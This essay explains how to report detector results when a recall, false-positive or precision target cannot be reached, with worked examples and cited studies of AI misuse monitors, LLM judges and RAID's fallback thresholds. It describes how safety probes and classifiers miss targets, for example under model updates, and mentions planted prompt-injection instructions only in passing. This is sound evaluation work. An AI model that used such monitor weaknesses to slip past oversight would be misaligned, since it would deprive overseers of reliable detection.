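# Reporting safety evaluation targets that a system cannot reach

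## Thresholds, recall and false-positive targets

AI developers rely on detectors to find harmful material in the traffic their systems handle, such as a user's request for help with a cyberattack or an agent's attempt to follow an instruction planted in an email. Some detectors are small classifiers, and others are language models prompted to act as judges. Evaluators who compare detectors usually set a requirement first, such as catching 95% of harmful cases or raising false alarms on at most 1% of benign ones, and then report how each detector performs under it.

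Some detectors cannot meet the target at any usable setting, so the evaluator must decide what to enter for them in the results table. The choice can change which system ranks first, because a zero, a blank and a near miss affect an average very differently. The problem arises from what a detector outputs and how the evaluator counts its errors.

### From a score to a decision

Most detectors give each input a score, which is higher for inputs that look more harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags any input that scores at or above it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement for Google's Gemini models. The probes are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, and when a score passes the threshold, Google can run a misuse mitigation instead of giving the normal reply.

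Lowering the threshold flags more harmful inputs but also more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the benign and low-risk requests that its classifiers block out of caution, and it made this margin wider for its model Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. As a result, the classifiers block more harmless prompts, but the company is more confident that they will catch the dangerous ones.

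Suppose a test set holds P harmful inputs and N benign ones. At threshold t the detector flags TP(t) of the harmful inputs (true positives) and FP(t) of the benign ones (false positives). Three rates follow:

- recall, also known as the true-positive rate (TPR) or sensitivity: TPR(t) = TP(t) / P
- false-positive rate: FPR(t) = FP(t) / N
- precision: TP(t) / (TP(t) + FP(t))

Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags, and the FPR is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct and, unlike the other two, depends on how common harm is in the data. On a test set of 20 harmful and 100 benign prompts, a detector with 60% recall and a 4% FPR raises 16 flags, 12 of them correct, for a precision of 75%. In traffic where one conversation in a thousand is harmful, 100,000 conversations contain 100 harmful ones. The same detector flags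 60 of those and 3,996 benign ones, so its precision falls to about 1.5%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) raises this objection to precision and to the F1 score, which combines precision with recall. It argues that misuse is far more common in a benchmark than in real traffic, so a benchmark F1 score reveals little about performance in deployment.

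An operating point is the pair of recall and FPR that one threshold produces. A target is the recall, FPR or precision that the evaluation requires. A cell is the entry in the results table for one system on one dataset at one target.

### Why evaluations fix one rate and report the other

Recall depends on both how well a detector separates harmful from benign inputs and how freely its operator lets it raise flags. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, the same pipeline had recall of 0.26, 0.44, 0.44 and 0.69 when refitted to review budgets of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. Comparing one product's recall at a 20% budget with a rival's at 1% would therefore not show which detector is better.

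A single summary score can hide the same difference. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares filters for harmful requests and responses. On requests, a DeepSeek model nearly matched the paper's own filter in F1 (88.5% against 88.8%). When each system had to keep its false alarms to 5% of safe items, DeepSeek caught 46.6% of harmful requests and the Iris filter caught 78.6%. Fixing one rate for all systems lets readers compare them directly on the other.

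Misuse evaluations mostly fix the false-positive rate. Harmless conversations make up nearly all real traffic, so even a 1% rate produces 10,000 false flags per million harmless conversations. If people review the flags, the limit depends on how many they have time to review, so Pramod and colleagues derive their false-positive budget from review capacity. If a flag interrupts the conversation, the limit depends on how much interruption users will tolerate. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, apply their probe's limit to whole conversations because one false flag can cut off an innocent session, however many harmless messages came before it.

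Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), of Anthropic's safeguards team, use such a budget in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. They have Claude write a short safety assessment of each conversation right after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, at a 1% FPR, these assessments flag 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures therefore measure agreement with that classifier. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), an evaluation of jailbreak detectors, also tests a 1% budget, as a stricter setting closer to deployment, alongside a 5% budget for comparison with earlier work.

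A requirement can also fix the detection rate and leave the FPR to be measured. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) presents a detector of malicious software packages and tunes it for two kinds of user. For companies, where a missed attack is the greater worry, the paper fixes the detection rate at 90%, and the FPR on its test data was 10%. In a 37-day trial at a company, that setting produced 46 false alerts, or 1.24 a day, a few minutes' work for an engineer. For the maintainers of PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, the paper fixes the FPR at 0.1%, which still meant about two false alarms a day.

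Some evaluators report both detection rate and false-positive rate (FPR) and leave readers to weigh them. *BELLS-O*, by Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, compares 28 supervision systems on both rates, along with speed and cost. Among content-moderation systems, the best specialised products detect about 95% of harmful content and the leading general-purpose models 94%, with FPRs of 2% or less in both groups. Readers can rank systems this way when the systems have similar results on one of the two rates. Otherwise, someone has to set a target first.

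### Why only certain pairs of rates exist

On a finite test set, recall and FPR are step functions of the threshold. Both stay constant until the threshold passes a score that some input received, and then they jump. If no input scored between 0.71 and 0.74, thresholds of 0.72 and 0.73 flag the same inputs and give the same rates. An operator therefore cannot set an arbitrary FPR and read off the matching recall, although the smooth curves in textbooks suggest this is possible.

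Song and Lee (2026), in *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, write out the counting for detectors that look for anomalies in images and video. List the distinct scores in the data from highest to lowest, u₁ > u₂ > … > u_J, and let p_j and n_j be the numbers of positive and negative examples with score u_j. With the threshold at u_j,

TP_j = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_j and FP_j = n₁ + n₂ + … + n_j.

A threshold flags either all the inputs that share a score or none of them. A test set with J distinct scores therefore has J + 1 operating points, one for each score and one for a threshold above them all. A judge that scores on a scale of k values has at most k + 1 operating points, however many prompts the test set contains.

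A straight line can join two neighbouring operating points on a graph, but no threshold produces the points between them. An operator could reach those points only by making some decisions at random, such as flagging a random quarter of the inputs with the top score, which would treat inputs with identical scores differently. Evaluators of detectors normally count a point as reachable only if some threshold produces it.

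### The best recall under a false-alarm limit

For a limit α on the FPR, the usual quantity to report is the highest recall that any threshold achieves within the limit:

TPR*(α) = max { TPR(t) : FPR(t) ≤ α }.

Lowering the threshold never reduces recall or the false-positive rate. Recall is therefore highest at the lowest threshold that keeps the false-positive rate within the limit α, and this threshold can be found in one pass down the list of scores. *Iris Content Guard* describes this method in nearly the same words, with α at 5%. Pramod and colleagues use the same quantity with α at 10%.

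The mirror image fixes recall at r or better and asks for the smallest price in false alarms:

FPR*(r) = min { FPR(t) : TPR(t) ≥ r }.

Here the answer sits at the highest threshold that still delivers the required recall.

If an evaluator chooses the threshold on one set of data and measures the detector on another, the false-positive rate can exceed the limit on the second set. Alfano and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged at most 5% of benign conversations in their validation data. On the test data, their probe flagged 5.44% of benign conversations and caught 93.1% of harmful chunks (short stretches of a conversation). Whether a suitable threshold exists is a separate question from whether its false-positive rate holds on new data, and from how many examples are needed to demonstrate a rate.

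### Two rules that meet almost any target

A threshold above every score flags nothing, so its recall and FPR are both 0, and it satisfies any limit on FPR. A threshold at the lowest score flags everything, so its recall and FPR are both 1, and either result can be achieved without a detector.

Because of these two rules, TPR*(α) and FPR*(r) always have a value, and a program that computes them will never report an error. Every target for recall alone or for FPR alone can technically be met, but sometimes only in a way that makes the monitor useless. A target is therefore called unreachable if no threshold meets it, or if a detector can meet it only by flagging nothing or flagging everything. A cell with an unreachable target is called an infeasible cell.

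The first half of the definition matters for precision targets and for targets that constrain two rates at once. Flagging nothing satisfies an FPR limit but fails any recall requirement attached to it, and its precision is undefined (zero divided by zero). Flagging everything gives a precision equal to the share of harmful inputs in the data.

The definition also distinguishes two kinds of zero recall. Suppose a detector gives its top score to one of a hundred benign prompts and to no harmful ones, and that lowering the threshold to the next score would exceed a 1% false-positive limit. The detector can meet the 1% target while still flagging something, so the cell is feasible, and its recall there is truly zero. An infeasible cell can also show zero recall when the detector works tolerably well, as in the next example.

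### A judge with five scores

In a hypothetical evaluation, a language model judge scores 100 benign and 20 harmful prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (clearly harmful). From score 5 down to 1, the benign counts are 4, 6, 10, 30 and 50, and the harmful counts are 12, 4, 2, 1 and 1. The running totals from score 5 down are the numbers of benign and harmful prompts flagged at each threshold. They define every operating point the judge has.

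| Threshold | Benign flagged | Harmful flagged | FPR | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 5 (flag nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| 5 | 4 | 12 | 4% | 60% | 75% |
| 4 | 10 | 16 | 10% | 80% | 62% |
| 3 | 20 | 18 | 20% | 90% | 47% |
| 2 | 50 | 19 | 50% | 95% | 28% |
| 1 (flag everything) | 100 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 17% |

The judge can meet many targets. With the FPR limited to 10%, it reaches 80% recall. With a 5% limit it reaches 60%, as it would with any limit from 4% to just under 10%, because it has no operating point between those rates. To get at least 85% recall, the evaluator must lower the threshold to 3, which gives 90% recall at an FPR of 20%.

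If the FPR limit is 1%, only the rule that flags nothing complies, so TPR*(1%) = 0. The next strictest rule flags only prompts with the top score, and it already flags 4 of the 100 benign prompts. But it also flags 12 of the 20 harmful ones, so the judge is far from worthless. No threshold meets a joint target of at least 90% recall and at most 5% FPR, because the recall needs a threshold of 3 or lower and the FPR needs 5 or higher. No threshold reaches 80% precision either, and the judge can achieve 99% recall only by flagging everything.

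*Agentic Commerce Bench* provides a close practical counterpart to the 1% case. A sizeable share of legitimate sessions had the highest risk score, and the only threshold that kept the block rate strictly under 1% was above every score in the data, so it would have blocked nothing. The developers allowed the threshold to overshoot and reported the resulting rates, which were 0.9%, 1.9% and 1.5% in three replications. Alfano and colleagues note a milder form of this problem in language-model classifiers that give whole-number scores from 0 to 100. Because scores are tied, moving to the next lower threshold can take the rate past the limit.

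One alternative is to choose a threshold without an FPR target. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as misses. A minimum always exists, so every system gets a threshold. With this weighting, the five-level judge would operate at threshold 5, where the sum is 10 × 0.04 + 0.40 = 0.80, compared with 1.20 at threshold 4 and 1.00 for flagging nothing. However, the method does not guarantee any particular FPR, and if false alarms count more than fifteen times as much as misses, the sum is lowest when the judge flags nothing.

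An evaluator whose table has a column headed "recall at 1% FPR" still has to fill the judge's cell, and could print any of four things:

- the result at a fallback threshold, one that misses the target because none meets it: 60% recall, at an FPR of 4%;
- a failure score, the worst possible value: 0% recall;
- nothing, with the cell left out of any average;
- an infeasibility flag, kept apart from the numbers: "unreachable, lowest usable FPR 4%".

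## Why a target can be out of reach

The five-score judge cannot meet a 1% false-positive limit because it gave its top score to four benign prompts. Other systems cannot reach their targets because they return no score, because an earlier filter has removed some of the harmful cases, or because harm is so rare that false alarms far outnumber correct flags. A small change to how the system reports its score would remove some of these limits, but others require a better detector.

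### Benign cases that share the top score

If n₁ of the N benign inputs have the top score, the strictest rule that flags anything has an FPR of n₁/N, so any lower FPR limit is unreachable. Similarly, if m of the P harmful inputs have the lowest score, only a rule that flags everything catches them, so usable recall cannot exceed 1 − m/P. For the five-score judge, this maximum is 95%.

Language models that act as judges often produce ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a judge rated candidate answers to 5,000 chatbot prompts, and its coarse scores tied in 67% of pairwise comparisons. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges' ratings bunch near the top of the scale, often above 8 out of 10 for the better answer and only slightly lower for the worse one. The judges in both papers rated answer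 quality, and a judge of harm may bunch its scores elsewhere. Bunching makes a strict FPR limit unreachable only if it puts benign cases at the harmful end of the scale.

Song and Lee show how such ties arise in vision-language models, which process both images and text. They asked these models whether a photograph showed a defective product or whether a video clip showed something violent or criminal. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer and then outputs one answer, a step called decoding. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.56 for one image and 0.94 for another, the model outputs "Yes" for both, and the output no longer shows which image had the higher probability. Song and Lee call this rank compression.

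To measure it, they computed two scores from the same model output. The decoded score is the value of the most probable answer. The probability-weighted score averages over all the answers:

s(x) = Σ v(a) · p(a | x),

where v(a) is the value of answer a on a scale from 0 to 1 and p(a | x) is the probability that the model gives it for input x. With four models, four benchmarks and seven answer scales, from Yes/No up to ratings between 0.0 and 9.0, there were 112 comparisons. The probability-weighted score ranked the inputs better in every one. Song and Lee then kept the decoded ranking and used the probabilities only to break its ties. This recovered at least 95% of the average gain on each benchmark, so ties account for nearly all of the loss.

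The table gives the highest recall within each of three FPR limits, averaged over the 28 combinations of model and answer scale. The first two benchmarks use product photographs, and the last two use video.

| Benchmark | Score | FPR ≤ 1% | FPR ≤ 5% | FPR ≤ 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | decoded | 34.9% | 40.6% | 42.8% |
| MVTec AD | probability-weighted | 61.4% | 70.7% | 76.1% |
| VisA | decoded | 19.7% | 23.6% | 24.9% |
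| VisA | probability-weighted | 42.0% | 56.6% | 63.4% |
| UCF-Crime | decoded | 1.0% | 17.4% | 38.9% |
| UCF-Crime | probability-weighted | 16.5% | 43.6% | 57.9% |
| XD-Violence | decoded | 0.3% | 7.6% | 24.5% |
| XD-Violence | probability-weighted | 10.6% | 39.6% | 66.5% |

On video, decoded answers are almost useless at a 1% limit. However, Song and Lee allow the rule that flags nothing, so a combination with no usable threshold counts as zero recall in the averages. The 1.0% average recall for UCF-Crime may therefore mix many zeros with a few moderate results.

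A finer answer scale seems an obvious remedy, but the models leave most of it unused. Offered 91 possible ratings on UCF-Crime, they gave 13.5 different ones on average. The probability-weighted scores took more than 69,500 values across 69,634 video segments. More values do not guarantee a better ranking, though. When Song and Lee ran one model at higher numerical precision, its distinct scores rose from 137 to 65,885, but its AUROC only moved from 85.26% to 85.27%. (AUROC is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half.)

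If a provider hides the probabilities, an evaluator can ask the same question many times and use the share of "Yes" answers as the score. With k repeats, the score can take k + 1 values. On MVTec AD, a single decoded answer gave a mean AUROC of 69.6%, 16 sampled answers gave 81.2%, and 256 gave 86.7%, compared with 88.9% for the probabilities themselves. Song and Lee simulated this sampling with open models and did not try it on commercial ones, where 256 calls per image would also be expensive. Probabilities are not always informative either. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of a reasoning model's scores were zero or one.

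### Systems that only answer yes or no

A system that returns only a verdict has two possible scores, so apart from flagging nothing or flagging everything, it has a single operating point, with recall r₀ and false-positive rate (FPR) f₀. That point meets an FPR limit α only if f₀ ≤ α, and a recall target r only if r₀ ≥ r. An operator willing to accept more false alarms for more detections cannot make that trade.

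In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) asked ten OpenAI and Anthropic models to review written requirements for engineered systems and compared the results with experts' judgements. The best Anthropic model found a median of 47% of the issues that the experts had identified, with 11% false flags, which is far from a target of 95% recall or a 5% false positive rate. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was a poor substitute for adjusting a threshold, because the error rates shifted only modestly and in no consistent direction across five temperatures.

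Some systems output a number but behave like yes-or-no systems. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a study of memory in long-running AI agents, uses language models to verify records. The scores from Gemma and Llama models were too close to binary to tune a threshold, so the study used their natural cut-off, the point where "yes" becomes more probable than "no". For a Qwen model, which gave graded scores, it chose a threshold with an FPR of at most 10%. The study then made comparisons only within each model, which is sound but gives up the ranking across models that a fixed-FPR table is meant to provide.

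If the developer has graded scores, the simplest fix is to keep them, as *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026) advises for language model judges. An outside evaluator of a closed product has fewer options. One is to run several yes-or-no detectors and count their flags. With three detectors, the operator can require one, two or three flags, which gives up to three usable operating points.

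### A ceiling set by an earlier stage

Running a strong model on all traffic is expensive, so many monitoring systems first use a cheap filter to pick out the inputs that deserve a closer look. Suppose the filter passes on a share r₁ of the harmful cases, and the second stage, at threshold t, flags a share r₂(t) of those it receives. Overall recall is then

r₁ × r₂(t) ≤ r₁.

If the filter passes on 85% of 200 harmful conversations, 170 reach the second stage and 30 are never scored there. To achieve 80% recall overall, the second stage must catch 160 of the 170, or 94%. No threshold can achieve 90% overall recall, because that requires catching 180 conversations and flagging everything the second stage receives would catch only 170. A program that searches for a threshold that gives 90% overall recall will therefore find none.

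*Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI-driven penetration testing, covers the simplest case, in which the two stages err independently. The recall of the whole system is then the product of the two stages' recalls, and its false-positive rate is the product of their false-positive rates. The survey warns that stages built on the same family of models tend to fail on the same inputs. When they do, an evaluator should measure the second stage's recall on the cases the filter passes on, since its recall on all cases may be different. The filter's recall limits the recall of the whole system whether or not the errors are independent.

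*WebOverlay* (2026) measured how a filter limits the recall of a system that detects overlays on web pages. The filter, a small network, screened 2,364 pages and forwarded the suspicious ones to the main model. With a cut-off of 0.25, it forwarded 74.7% of pages, which contained 86.4% of the overlays, so the system could not exceed 86.4% recall. At 0.50, it forwarded 36.4% of pages and only 60.2% of the overlays. At 0.10, it missed no overlays but forwarded 98.9% of pages, so the main model still had to process nearly all of them. The paper recommends running the main model on every page and using the filter only to cope with peak load.

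In a longer pipeline, you can't tell from the final recall which stages lost the cases. *Operationalizing Linguistic Methods through Prompt-Engineering Skills* (2026) describes a system that uses five successive filters to find new Chinese words online. It found 16.8% of the words on a reference list. The first filter kept only 41.5% of the listed words, so adjusting the later filters could not have raised recall above 41.5%. Two of the five filters caused 83.7% of the misses, so those two are the ones to repair.

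Records of past mistakes give a different kind of upper bound on recall. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) derives one for content moderation. If a platform correctly removed T items and later confirmed, after user reports, that it had wrongly left up C others, its recall over that period was at most T/(T + C). With 9,000 correct removals and 1,500 confirmed misses, the maximum is 85.7%. Actual recall may be much lower, because users do not report every miss. If the target was above this maximum, the platform missed it, but the bound does not show whether another threshold would have met it. The paper is purely theoretical and does not apply the bound to real data.

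### Harm that is too rare for the precision target

The earlier drop in precision from 75% on a test set to about 1.5% in real traffic follows from a general formula. If a share π of all inputs is harmful, a detector with recall r and false-positive rate f has

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

To reach a precision of at least q, the detector therefore needs

f ≤ r × π/(1 − π) × (1 − q)/q.

In traffic where one conversation in a thousand is harmful, 50% precision at 60% recall requires a false positive rate of about 0.06%. The five-score judge's lowest usable rate is 4%, which is about 67 times too high.

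Even a perfect ranking can miss a precision target if the evaluation also fixes coverage, the share of cases that the system must select. If a share p of the cases is positive and the system selects a share c, precision cannot exceed min(1, p/c), because the selection cannot contain more positives than exist. Suppose a review team must check the riskiest 2% of conversations and only 0.5% are harmful. At least three-quarters of what the team reads will be harmless, whichever detector ranks the conversations. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same bound to diagnosis. In that study, the first guess of small language models is right for at most 4.6% of ultra-rare cases, so their accuracy on a selected tenth of those cases cannot exceed 46%, and a 50% target is out of reach.

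A detector that performs well on a balanced test can also miss its target in operation if positives are rare. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that searches satellite radar images for internal waves, which travel below the ocean surface. Its classifier had 79.4% precision on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives. In operation, where about one image in twenty shows a wave, it had 19.2% precision and 96.3% recall at the default threshold. A higher threshold raised precision to 46.4% but lowered recall to 81.8%. The project's target was an F1 score of 0.95, which neither of the two classifiers it had operated reached at any threshold.

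Recalibrating the scores to match real probabilities could not close this gap, because recalibration keeps the inputs in the same order and so leaves precision at a given recall unchanged. Training on a wider variety of wave-free images helped. After this and other changes, a new model had 92.7% precision on a sealed test set with a realistic share of waves, at a threshold chosen to keep recall at 80% or more.

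### Undefined, missed on transfer, or not found

Three other conditions can leave the same gap in a results table even though the target may be reachable. (A test set can also be too small to show whether a detector meets a target, which is a question of sample size.)

Recall is undefined at every threshold if the test set has no harmful cases. This happened in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026), which tested a classifier meant to catch malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to the next. A case counted as positive only if the planted instruction took effect on two later agents. With agents built on gpt-6-luna, 19 of 72 attempts succeeded and the classifier caught 11 of them, a recall of 57.9%. With gpt-6.1-sol, none succeeded, so Xiao reported recall as "N/A". A zero would have wrongly implied that the classifier had missed successful attacks, when the agents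 had resisted them all. The false positive rate was still measurable, and it was poor, with the classifier flagging 98 of 192 legitimate replies.

A threshold can also miss its target on new data by far more than the slight overshoot Alfano and colleagues saw. The internal-wave detector's recall in live operation was 66.9%, well below the 80% floor. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, measured the effect for seven vision-language models that judge whether content is unsafe. They chose thresholds that kept the FPR to 5% on the training part of UnsafeBench, a set of images, using three scoring methods: an average over 15 wordings of the prompt, and two methods that each picked a single wording. On UnsafeBench's test part, the average FPR across models was 5.4% to 6.0%, depending on the method. On HoliSafe-Bench,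 which pairs images with text queries, the same thresholds gave 16.2% to 17.4%.

Those averages hide large differences between models. The FPR on HoliSafe-Bench ranged from 2.6% to 27.0% with the 15-wording score, and from 0.4% to 52.1% with one of the single-wording methods. Even after the scores were calibrated on the training data, the average FPR was 17.4% or 19.5%. The 5% target was still reachable on the new data, though for Gemma-3-12B-IT reaching it greatly reduced recall. The transferred threshold for that model flagged 21.0% of safe inputs and caught 41.5% of unsafe ones. When Weng and colleagues used the HoliSafe-Bench labels to find the result at exactly 5%, interpolating between neighbouring thresholds, the same score caught 12.2% of unsafe inputs.

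A threshold can fail in this way even when the inputs stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activations of language models, fixed each threshold at a 1% FPR, and then replaced the underlying model with an updated one. In the worst of 18 cases, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another, it fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value, and recall dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every case, so a check of the ranking alone would have missed both failures. In the first nine cases, Shire and Kim reset the threshold using stored benign prompts scored by the new model, which required no new labels and brought the average FPR back to within 4% of its target.

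Finally, the evaluator's program may fail to find a suitable threshold even though one exists. Suppose a detector gives most inputs scores between 0.99 and 1, and a program tries thresholds in steps of 0.01. At 0.99 the FPR is 3%, and at 1.00 the detector flags nothing, so the program reports that a 1% limit is unreachable. A threshold of 0.996 might have given an FPR of 0.8% and a recall of 55%. Trying every distinct score as a threshold avoids this mistake. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tests whether a score can tell authorised from unauthorised tool use by AI agents. It tries every distinct score, the gaps between scores and both extremes, for a total of 386 thresholds per scoring method. None of them cleanly separated authorised from unauthorised use, and because the search was exhaustive, a poor choice of thresholds cannot explain the result.

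Programs can also make the opposite mistake by reporting an operating point that does not exist. Xiao found that all 21 published results for the agent classifier came from interpolating along a curve. Applying the thresholds directly changed the FPR in 19 of them and at least one of the two rates in all 21. Song and Lee report a similar distortion for precision. For one model's Yes/No answers on XD-Violence, no threshold that flagged anything had precision above 52.2%. But a common method of summarising precision over all recall levels gave 74.1%, because it draws straight lines between the operating points and counts the unattainable values along them.

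The fixes differ from one condition to the next:

| Condition | What it says about the system | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Benign cases tie at the top score | Its scores are too coarse for a strict limit, though it may still hold useful information | Token probabilities, or an average of repeated answers |
| Only yes-or-no output | Its one usable operating point misses the target | Access to the underlying score, or a count of flags from several detectors |
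| Ceiling from an earlier stage | The first filter loses harmful cases, and the later stage may be sound | A looser or better filter, or none |
| Harm too rare for the precision target | It raises too many false alarms for this traffic, or must select more cases than there are positives | A detector that separates the classes better, lower coverage, or a lower target |
| Undefined rate | Nothing about that rate | Test data that contain harmful cases |
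| Missed on transfer | The old threshold does not suit the new data or model, but another may | A threshold re-set on data from the new setting |
| Threshold not found | Nothing, because the fault lies in the search | A search over every distinct score |

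## Reporting the nearest reachable threshold

With a fallback threshold, the evaluator enters the five-score judge's 60% recall at 4% FPR under "recall at 1% FPR", because 4% is the lowest FPR at which the judge flags anything. This keeps the table complete, so every system's average covers the same datasets. The entry also describes a rule that an operator could run, which is to flag every prompt that scores 5. A zero or a blank would hide that rule from a team that can accept a 4% FPR.

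Targets are also round numbers that only approximate what operators need. Few operators who ask for 5% would reject a good detector at 6%, and a threshold that meets a limit on one dataset often exceeds it on the next, as Alfano and colleagues' threshold did. An evaluator who rejects a detector for missing its target by half a point is therefore applying a stricter standard than the detector will face in deployment.

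The size of the miss matters a great deal. One set of results from a widely used 2024 benchmark includes misses of one percentage point and of more than forty.

### How RAID set its thresholds

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tests twelve detectors of machine-written text, four of them commercial. The positives here are machine-written texts instead of harmful prompts, and a false positive means a human author is wrongly suspected of using AI. The benchmark has up to about 2,000 human documents in each of eight domains, such as news, poetry and recipes. Eleven language models wrote counterparts under various sampling settings. With adversarial edits added, the collection exceeds six million texts.

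Dugan and colleagues fixed the false positive rate at 5% and reported recall, which they call accuracy. They rejected the F1 score partly because their data contain about forty machine-written texts for every human one, which inflates precision. Default thresholds were also unsuitable for comparing detectors, because at a threshold of 0.5, GLTR flagged 99.3% of human texts, FastDetectGPT flagged 23.2%, and Binoculars flagged almost none.

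A single threshold per detector would have hidden large differences between domains. With the overall FPR at 5%, GLTR flagged 33.4% of human-written recipes, RADAR flagged 20.4% of human-written film reviews, and Originality flagged 13% of human-written Wikipedia articles. Dugan and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each detector in each domain. This made the comparison fairer but gave each detector eight targets to meet.

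Their program searched for each threshold as follows:

1. It started at the mean score of the human texts and moved the threshold in steps towards the target FPR.
2. Whenever it overshot, it halved the step and reversed direction.
3. It stopped once the FPR was within 0.0005 of the target (0.05 percentage points), or after 50 iterations.
4. If it ran out of iterations, it took the threshold whose FPR was closest to the target from below.
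5. If no threshold gave an FPR below the target, it recorded the failure and took the closest FPR above.

Only the last step produces a fallback threshold, because an FPR below 5% satisfies a 5% limit. The order of the last two steps matters because a program that takes the nearest rate on either side can miss a target the detector can meet. Suppose the limit for the five-score judge is 8%. The judge meets this limit at an FPR of 4%, with 60% recall, but 10% is nearer to 8%, so the program would report the 80% recall at that rate instead. The speech-processing toolkit ESPnet has a function that appears to work this way, choosing thresholds that minimise the difference between target and achieved error rates.

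### ZeroGPT under a 5% heading

One commercial detector, ZeroGPT, could not get below an overall FPR of 16.9%. Even at a threshold of 1.000, it flagged 29% of human news articles, 48% of human Wikipedia articles and 52% of human recipes, because it gave so many of them its top score. In those three domains, the program used a fallback threshold. Dugan and colleagues printed the results in tables headed "FPR=5%" and put an asterisk after ZeroGPT's name.

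The recall figures below are for texts without adversarial edits.

| Domain | ZeroGPT's recall under "FPR=5%" | FPR at the threshold used | FPR at a threshold of 1.000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 72.2% | 29% | 29% |
| Wikipedia | 70.6% | 48% | 48% |
| Recipes | 63.7% | 52% | 52% |
| Books | 73.3% | 9% | 1% |
| Reviews | 68.6% | 5% | 5% |
| Poetry | 50.0% | 5% | 0% |
| Abstracts | 60.3% | 4% | 0% |
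| Reddit | 65.1% | 1% | 0% |

ZeroGPT did well on Reddit posts, catching 65.1% of the machine-written ones at a 1% FPR, while its competitor GPTZero caught 57.0% at 5%. On recipes, ZeroGPT caught 63.7%, but at a 52% FPR. That is nearly useless, since flagging a random 52% of all recipes would catch 52% of the machine-written ones. Yet ZeroGPT's printed recall figures for Reddit posts and recipes differ by less than two points.

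Across the eight domains, ZeroGPT's average FPR at the thresholds used was 19.1%, almost four times the rate in the heading. This was higher than its 16.9% with a single threshold of 1.000, because the program loosened the threshold in domains where ZeroGPT's FPR was below the target.

The entry for books should not have been a fallback, because a threshold of 1.000 gave an FPR of 1%. The program instead used 0.250, where the FPR was 9%. Smaller cases of the same kind have no asterisk. Winston, another commercial detector, has an FPR of 6.0% on abstracts, although a threshold of 0.892 gave 0.0%. FastDetectGPT has 5.5% on recipes, although a threshold of 0.920 gave 2.2%. In these cases, the search may never have tried a compliant threshold, or the code may have chosen the rate nearest 5%, whether above or below it, since 9% and 1% are equally far from 5%. A fallback entry can therefore result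 from a fault in the search, which an evaluator can rule out by trying every distinct score as a threshold.

Winston's result is also a reason for tolerance. Its recall on abstracts was 94.7%, the highest of the twelve detectors, and few readers would want to lose that result over one percentage point. ZeroGPT's result on Wikipedia is much harder to defend, because its 70.6% recall is higher than GPTZero's 62.8% and Winston's 54.9%, and both of those detectors kept to the 5% limit.

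### What RAID did next

*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the benchmark, in which nine teams entered 23 detectors. The paper reports using the same search, but it describes only choosing the closest FPR below the target and gives no rule for a detector with no FPR below the target. The two main results tables mark no missed targets, so readers cannot tell from them whether every detector met the target or whether some entries are fallbacks.

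The competition's test set had 200 human texts per domain, so the FPR moved in steps of half a percentage point. Only a threshold that flagged exactly ten human texts fell within the search's tolerance. If tied scores made exactly ten impossible, the threshold had to flag nine or fewer. If more than ten human texts shared a detector's top score, it had no usable threshold within the limit.

The benchmark's software had a similar gap. According to an early version of RAID's documentation, the evaluation program returned a detector's accuracy "at the target false positive rate", along with the thresholds it had found. The documentation did not cover detectors that could not reach the target.

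RAID's public leaderboard dropped fallback scores in July 2025. The code change, *Add metric toggles to leaderboard + Remove failed FPR scores* (liamdugan, 2025), came from the account of RAID's lead author. It added a 1% target beside the 5% one, replaced a detector's score with an empty value at any target the detector misses, and introduced a warning for people who submit such a detector.

In an example record in the update, the detector catches all 200 machine-written abstracts at a 5% FPR. Its AUROC is 0.999, which means it ranks the texts almost perfectly, but its entry at the 1% target is empty. A fallback threshold would have kept some evidence of that ranking in the 1% column.

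### Why a larger overrun scores better

A reader who looks under "recall at 1% FPR" and finds 60% will assume the judge caught 60% of harmful prompts while flagging 1% of benign ones. Using that label for a result measured at a higher FPR favours the systems that miss the target by the most.

For example, suppose the developer of the five-score judge merges the top two scores, so that prompts that used to score 4 or 5 now get the same score. The strictest rule that flags anything then flags more harmful prompts and more benign ones. Merging more scores into the top one increases both numbers further.

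| Version of the judge | Lowest usable FPR | Recall printed under "1% FPR" |
|---|---|---|
| All five scores | 4% | 60% |
| Top two merged | 10% | 80% |
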